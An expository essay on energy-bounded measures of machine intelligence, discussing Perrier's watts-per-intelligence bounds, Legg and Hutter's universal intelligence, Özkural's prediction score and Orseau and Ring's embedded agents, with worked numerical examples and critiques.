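A learner can use stored knowledge many times, so the energy spent on acquiring it may pay off later. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, compares such knowledge to a chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up. His main theorem limits how much a system's stored information, S, can speed up its work on a class of tasks:

log2(speed-up) ≤ K(C) − K(C|S) + a constant

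Here C is a description of what the tasks have in common. The right side is the algorithmic information S contains about C, meaning how many bits shorter the shortest program for C becomes when S is available. If a system already contains 40 bits of a 100-bit description, the speed-up is at most a factor of about 2^40, or roughly a trillion.

The proof is short because the theorem follows mostly from the assumptions about search time. Perrier assumes that a solver has to reconstruct C, and that finding a program of length l takes time proportional to 2^l, as in Levin search. The search takes about 2^K(C) steps without S and about 2^K(C|S) with it, and dividing the first number by the second gives the theorem. The theorem thus restates a property of Levin search, that each bit the searcher already knows halves the remaining work. The Towers of Hanoi experiment fits this well, since a stored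 solution that saved about 11 bits made the search roughly 1,000 times faster.

The limit can fail outside this cost model. In the earlier hidden-subset example, the advantage of Gaussian elimination over trying every subset grows without bound, even though the elimination program has a fixed length and so contains a fixed amount of information. Perrier avoids such cases by counting general improvements as part of the baseline, so that the speed-up includes only what comes from knowing C. That makes the theorem consistent, but we can't use it to determine how much faster a cleverer method might be.

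### When does stored knowledge pay for itself?

Perrier next derives a minimum energy for putting the information into the system. He concludes that a system that ends up with μ bits of information about C must have erased at least μ bits minus the number already contained in its training data and design.

Perrier's example is a class C of 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables that all have the same 1,024 solutions. About 1,100 bits describe this set of solutions. Five randomly chosen solutions leave about 600 of those bits undetermined, so in Perrier's account the learner has to supply them by erasing 600 bits. But erasing bits can't reveal which solutions are missing. His own proof uses a data-processing rule under which a simple deterministic process can't end up with noticeably more algorithmic information about C than its input had. A random guess would get the missing 600 bits right with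 a probability of about 2^-600. The learner therefore needs more data, and once the data contain the missing information, the minimum energy in his account is zero.

A minimum for storage does follow from the argument about blank memory. Storing 1,100 bits in reused memory takes at least 1,100 · kT ln 2 to clear the space, even if the training data contain every one of them. This is enough to keep the last part of Perrier's argument, which calculates how often the system must be used before the investment pays off:

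minimum number of uses = storage energy / (energy saved per use − energy to reset the system after each use)

If the reset takes more energy than a use saves, the system never breaks even.

The minimum number of uses is small. A speed-up of Γ requires at least about log2 Γ stored bits. If the fast system erases at least one bit per use, the slow one erases at least Γ, so each use saves at least Γ − 1 erasures. If the hardware is equally efficient and the reset takes no energy, the formula gives a minimum of at most log2 Γ / (Γ − 1) uses. This bound is always below 1.5, and it is about 0.01 for a speed-up of 1,000.

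In Perrier's example, using the stored knowledge once saves much more energy than was spent on it. He assumes hardware that needs a billion times Landauer's minimum energy. Searching all 2^100 combinations would then take about 3.6 × 10^18 joules, while listing the 1,024 known solutions would take about 3 × 10^-9 joules. The comparison overstates the advantage of stored knowledge, because every formula in the class has the same answer, so a system that had solved one could repeat the result for the others. Perrier excludes lookup tables from his definition of a catalyst because they don't help with new tasks, but here a table with one entry would answer every task in the class.

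The energy saving also depends on the slow system erasing bits as it searches. A reversible search would take as many steps but could release almost no heat, so prior knowledge would save a lot of time but very little energy.

The energy actually used to train an existing system determines when it breaks even. If the larger Pythia model saved one joule per query compared with an alternative that needed no training, it would have to answer 7.3 billion queries to recover its estimated training energy. Clearing enough memory for its parameters would take at least 4.6 × 10^-11 joules, far less than the one joule saved on a single query.

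## Can energy-bounded measures rank the intelligence of inductive systems?

The energy a system saves per query doesn't measure its intelligence. Energy-bounded algorithmic entropy, H_e, doesn't either, because Özkural defines it for a string and not for the system that predicts the string. If two predictors receive the same data, H_e is the same for both, even if only one finds the pattern.

To score a system, we need a set of problems, a weight for each problem and a measure of how well the system does on it. Energy can affect the score either by helping determine how difficult a problem is or by counting against a system that uses a lot of it. H_e is suited to grading problems by difficulty, but it doesn't measure the energy a particular system uses on them.

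### A score over all environments

The best-known formal score leaves energy out altogether. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The score of an agent π, which they call its universal intelligence, is

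Υ(π) = sum of 2^-K(μ) · V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

The longer account, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), compares some simple agents. One environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that only records which actions were rewarded after the latest observation can't learn to alternate. One that also remembers its last two actions can, and it does at least as well in other environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2^-1000 to the score, while mastering a 20-bit environment can add about a millionth. AIXI, which no machine can run, gets the maximum score.

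Legg and Hutter justify the weights with a typical test question. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term. Anyone who answers 10 is relying on Occam's razor, so Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should reward its use.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is stronger here than against Solomonoff induction, because a predictor converges with any positive weights, but the weights can decide which of two agents ranks first. An agent that masters one 20-bit environment scores about 10,000 times as much as one that masters a hundred 40-bit environments, and equal weights would reverse the order. Legg and Hutter also concede that a different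 universal machine can change the ranking, though they expect little change among highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

### Grading the questions by time or energy

No machine can compute Υ, because it contains K. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with Levin's Kt, or using the speed prior, so that an environment counts for less if it takes long to compute.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, graded by their Kt. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, which makes the answer unambiguous and less dependent on the choice of machine. According to *Universal Intelligence*, the test gave reasonable results when people took it. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo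 and David Dowe proposed another test that uses a complexity measure similar to Kt.

Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test is that the person or machine taking it watches but never acts. This is a real limitation when testing agents, but it hardly matters for a system whose only job is to predict.

H_e could replace Kt in such a test. But if every step uses the same energy, H_e differs from Kt by a constant, so the questions keep the same order of difficulty. In Υ, the same change multiplies every weight by the same factor, which can't change the ranking of agents. Only uneven energy use could change the order, and its effect on H_e is usually small.

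Kt and H_e both describe the problem rather than the agent, so an agent that uses a billion joules to solve it gets the same credit as one that uses a single joule.

### A score for prediction alone

Özkural's 2017 measure applies to predictors directly. He defines intelligence as the capability of a mechanism to solve prediction problems, which also covers systems that aren't agents, such as expert systems. Özkural gives the score of a physical mechanism π as

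Υ_O(π) = sum of 2^-H(μ) · Ψ(μ, π) over all sources μ in the observable universe

H(μ) is again his notation for K(μ). Each source produces pairs of questions and answers, and Ψ measures how well the models that π finds fit them:

Ψ = sum of 2^-length(O) · (probability O gives the answers) over the models O found

A mechanism that could try every model would get the maximum score. Özkural notes that the amount of computation a real mechanism uses limits its Ψ, but the formula has no term for energy, so a machine that uses a thousand times as much energy to find the same models gets the same score.

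The formula has two other problems. Once enough data have ruled out the wrong models, the source's complexity counts twice, because the right model is about H(μ) bits long. A deterministic source then contributes about 2^(-2H(μ)), so ten extra bits of complexity reduce its influence by a factor of about a million instead of a thousand. Random sources also count for almost nothing. If the answers to 100 questions are coin tosses, even the right model gives them a probability of only 2^-100. Dividing by the probability the source assigns to the answers would fix the second problem, because a predictor would then lose nothing for failing to predict chance.

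Özkural argues that agents don't need a separate measure. He turns an agent's history into questions about how much reward followed an action, so 1,000 steps yield about 500,000 questions. An agent that can answer such questions about the future only has to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and he doubts that this choice requires intelligence. However, the reward that followed an action also depends on how the agent behaved afterwards, so the action with the highest predicted reward is not always the first step of the best plan.

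He also applies the score to agents that follow Karl Friston's free energy principle, under which a system must keep its free energy low to maintain its order. Despite the name, this free energy is essentially a measure of prediction error, so it doesn't supply the missing energy term.

### Dividing by energy

The simplest way to account for a system's energy use is to divide its performance by the energy it uses. Özkural credits Solomonoff's *Progress in Incremental Machine Learning* (2003) with first formalizing energy efficiency as a goal for a self-improving system, and gives the unit as bits per second per joule.

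Dividing by both time and energy makes the score depend on the length of the test. Suppose a machine gains 300 bits in one second with one joule, for a score of 300. If it does three such jobs in a row, it gains 900 bits in three seconds with three joules, and its score falls to 100. The measure can therefore compare two systems only on the same workload.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the other way round. He replaces Υ with a score I on a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a mark between 0 and 1. If the system uses energy E over a time τ, its watts per intelligence are

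Φ = E / (τ · I)

and a lower value is better. He derives a minimum for Φ in three steps:

1. A task requires N irreversible bit operations. With a hardware overhead of F, the energy is E = F · N · kT ln 2.
2. Intelligence is at most proportional to these operations, so I ≤ αN for some constant α.
3. Dividing the energy by τ and I gives Φ ≥ F · kT ln 2 / (ατ).

Suppose a system scores 80 points, and each point takes a trillion irreversible operations on hardware that uses a billion times Landauer's minimum energy per operation. At room temperature the system uses about 230 joules. If the test lasts 100 seconds, its average power is 2.3 watts, or 0.029 watts per point. The formula in step 3 gives the same figure by dividing the energy per operation by the points per operation and then by the length of the test.

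If the same system takes 1,000 seconds and uses the same 230 joules, Φ falls to 0.0029. Working more slowly thus improves watts per intelligence but worsens bits per second per joule. When every system has the same amount of time, Φ ranks them by energy per point, which is easier to interpret.

Perrier uses Φ to compare the same algorithm running on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a brain-inspired chip, and expects Φ to be lowest on the brain-inspired chip. The algorithm gives identical answers on all three, so the comparison ranks the hardware and gives no reason to call the algorithm more intelligent on one chip than on another.

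### Does intelligence require irreversible operations?

Perrier's bound depends on step 2, which he justifies by saying that intelligent agents plan by comparing possible futures. An agent that settles on one plan merges many possible histories into a single decision, and an agent that reuses its memory overwrites its earlier contents. He considers these operations irreversible even if the underlying physics is reversible, and he assumes that the kind of intelligence he is studying needs them.

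Bennett's method of reversible computing is a counterexample. Suppose an agent examines a thousand possible futures before making a yes-or-no decision, and an ordinary computer erases 10^12 bits doing this. A reversible computer can examine the same futures, make the same decision and get the same score while erasing at most one bit. The constant α would have to be 10^12 times larger for the bound to cover this machine. If the machine keeps a record of its decisions, it erases nothing. Step 2 then limits its intelligence to zero, even though it performs just as well.

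In Perrier's "reversible limit", only the hardware overhead disappears. The N operations remain because he regards them as part of the task. That is reasonable for a task such as clearing a disk, but choosing the best of a thousand plans doesn't in itself require erasing anything.

A weaker version of the assumption may still hold for many real agents. Reversible computing takes extra memory or steps, and an agent with little memory and a tight deadline may have to overwrite old data. The relation between its score and its erasures then depends on its hardware and deadline, so someone would have to measure it. Perrier acknowledges that he assumes the link between irreversibility and intelligence and that nobody knows how widely it applies.

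He also argues that compression must use energy, because a system that shortens its internal model discards or merges states. This is true if the system discards information, but Li and Vitányi's method for erasing strings begins with a reversible compression step.

His second theorem is meant to bound intelligence per watt using the probability of a change in the system's state and the information lost. The right side adds a term divided by time to one that isn't, so the units don't match. The three steps above imply that intelligence per watt is at most ατ / (F · kT ln 2), which is the first theorem inverted.

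### Two predictors

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the formula. Suppose a simple code needs 2,000 bits for some data. Predictor A shortens this to 1,100 bits, including its own program, and uses 9 joules. Predictor B shortens it to 1,700 bits and uses 1 joule. Both draw one watt, so A runs for nine seconds and B for one.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved | 900 | 300 | A |
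| Bits saved per joule | 100 | 300 | B |
| Bits saved per second per joule | 11 | 300 | B |
| Watts per bit saved, each over its own running time | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | A |
| Watts per bit saved, both over nine seconds | 0.0011 | 0.00037 | B |
| Code length plus log2 of the energy in joules | 1,103 | 1,700 | A |

A predicts better than B by 600 bits. Solomonoff points out in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* that we can always compare two approximations to the universal prior this way. But B saves three times as many bits per joule as A.

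The last row applies the formula for H_e to each predictor together with its compressed data. A would remain ahead until it used 2^600 times as much energy as B, or more than 10^180 joules. The logarithm makes sense in Levin search, where each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try, but it gives energy almost no weight when used to compare finished predictors.

The ratio has the opposite fault. A predictor that saves one bit with a millionth of a joule would beat both A and B, with a score of a million bits per joule. Likewise, in the linear regression example, 12 data points give about 30 times as many bits per joule at the minimum heat as 1,002 points do, but a much less accurate slope. A ratio needs at least a minimum standard of performance, or it will give high scores to systems that do almost nothing.

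The ratio of bits saved per joule is still the right measure when energy is scarce and many equally valuable data sets are available. With nine joules, B can process nine data sets and save 2,700 bits, while A can process one and save 900. With only one data set, running B nine times still saves 300 bits, compared with 900 for A.

If we set how many bits a joule is worth, we can compare the predictors without a ratio. A saves 600 more bits than B and uses 8 more joules, so it saves 75 bits per extra joule. A is the better choice if a joule is worth less than 75 bits, and B is better if it is worth between 75 and 300. If a joule is worth more than 300 bits, neither predictor is worth running.

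### Budgets and curves

We can fix an energy budget and compare how well systems do within it. B does best with one joule, and A does best with nine. Solomonoff treated time in the same way. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he classes inductive inference as "time limited optimization", along with taking six months to design the cheapest car that meets given specifications.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality is a general form of this idea. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe it as choosing, among all the programs that a given machine M can run, the program π that maximizes

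sum of p(q) · V(π, q) over the environments q

where p(q) is the probability of each environment and V the program's performance there. At each step the program gets a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds, and if it hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default one. A program that needs 0.05 seconds per decision therefore takes the default action at least four times out of five. An energy allowance per step could replace the time limit, which would give an energy-bounded score for systems rather than strings.

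The result still depends on the size of the energy allowance. Plotting performance against energy avoids the need to choose one. B's curve rises from 0 to 300 bits at one joule, and A's rises from 0 to 900 bits at nine joules. If one system's curve were never below the other's, we could call that system better without further assumptions. Here the curves cross, so neither system is better at every allowance.

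To turn the curves into a single ranking, we have to say how likely each budget is. Suppose at least one joule is always available, and at least nine joules are available with probability q. A then saves 900q bits on average and B saves 300, so A ranks higher if q is more than one third. A system that contained both programs and chose between them according to its budget would match the better one every time, apart from the small amount of energy used to choose. This advantage would appear in its curve but not in its highest ratio, which would be no better than B's.

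*Universal Intelligence* reports that Warren D. Smith proposed a similar measure for time, in which an agent works through a series of problems and its intelligence is its total score as a function of time. He restricted the problems to those a machine can solve in polynomial time. Legg and Hutter object that an agent able to solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. Their objection is a good reason not to build today's computational limits into the choice of problems.

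### Scores for real models

Takahashi and Hayashi's 2026 figures for two Pythia language models show the same difficulties in practice. The smaller model needs 3.44 bits per token after 2.9 × 10^9 joules of training, and the larger model needs 2.98 bits per token after 7.3 × 10^9 joules.

To calculate the bits saved, we have to choose a simpler code for comparison. If that code needs 4 bits per token, the smaller model saves 0.19 bits per token for every billion joules of training and the larger saves 0.14. If it needs 3.5 bits, the smaller model saves 0.02 and the larger saves 0.07. The ranking therefore depends on which code we choose, and a more efficient code favors the larger model.

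The ranking also depends on hardware: even with the 4-bit code, the larger model would rank higher if its training hardware were 1.4 times as efficient. The estimates leave out the energy needed to run the models after training. Such a score is therefore meaningful only when published with its benchmark, its hardware and a list of what the energy figure includes.

### Agents that run inside their environment

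Orseau and Ring include resource limits in a different way. They criticize Υ because an agent designed to maximize it, namely AIXI, would compute forever and never act. In their own measure the environment also computes the agent, just as physics runs a real computer. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's memory at step t, program included. The value of a history is

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = sum of ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)] over all possible π_t

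Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into π_t. The utility u measures how desirable the history is, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a chosen length.

The formula needs no separate time limit because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a pattern in a cellular automaton and earns utility for as long as its "heart" survives. It has to avoid other patterns that may drift in and destroy the heart, and the automaton keeps running while the agent computes.

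Energy can enter the formula in the same way. Suppose a robot has 45 joules and must make ten forecasts before it can recharge. Predictor A uses 9 joules per forecast, so the robot would stop after five. Predictor B uses 1 joule per forecast, so the robot would reach the charger with 35 joules left. If the robot were connected to the mains, A would be the better choice. The formula covers both cases without anyone having to decide how many bits a joule is worth, because energy matters only through its effect on what the robot achieves.

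The difficulty is specifying ρ and u. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which is meant to describe the universe we live in. Asking for an agent that does well in every environment doesn't avoid the choice. If the environment can read the agent's program, then for every agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives all other agents the maximum reward.

### Is thrift part of intelligence?

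Several definitions of intelligence mention limited resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argue that we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as a key goal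 of AI research, but separate from intelligence.

The rat example is a convincing argument against defining intelligence as a ratio, because a ratio would rank the rat far above the person although both can do the same things. The argument has less force against Wang, who claims only that intelligence consists in coping with insufficient resources, not that a system becomes more intelligent by using fewer of them.

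Resource limits would also make a difference in Legg and Hutter's own formula, where the environment waits for each action. An agent that needs a million years per move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once, though it would fail at nearly everything in a world that doesn't wait. Limits may be unavoidable in reality, but they affect the score only if the formula includes them, as Russell's and Orseau and Ring's do.

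The philosopher Ned Block's example of a giant lookup table illustrates the disagreement. A table with a ready answer for every possible 200-bit history would need about 10^60 entries, ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how such a machine works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Someone who thinks intelligence means finding answers with limited resources would say the table avoids the problem instead of solving it. Both sides agree about what the table can do and that nobody could build it, so part of the dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence".

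François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A system that learns a game from ten examples is more intelligent in this sense than one that needs a million, regardless of how much energy each uses. Legg and Hutter's measure Υ partly reflects this kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns quickly from data collects more reward.

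*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based entirely on learning efficiency for assuming unlimited computing resources and a constant learning rate, when real learners improve at different rates at different stages. It describes a definition based on adaptation to an environment as simpler because that definition doesn't need these assumptions. The point about learning rates also applies to bits per joule. A learner that gains 50 bits from its first joule and 5 from its second has no single efficiency, and its average score depends on when the test stops.

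Data efficiency is more plausibly part of intelligence than energy efficiency is. How much a system infers from ten examples depends on its method of inference, and would be the same on any computer that ran the program to the end. Its energy use also depends on the hardware. Moving predictor A to hardware ten times as efficient would reduce its energy use from 9 joules to 0.9 and raise its ratio above B's without changing its predictions.
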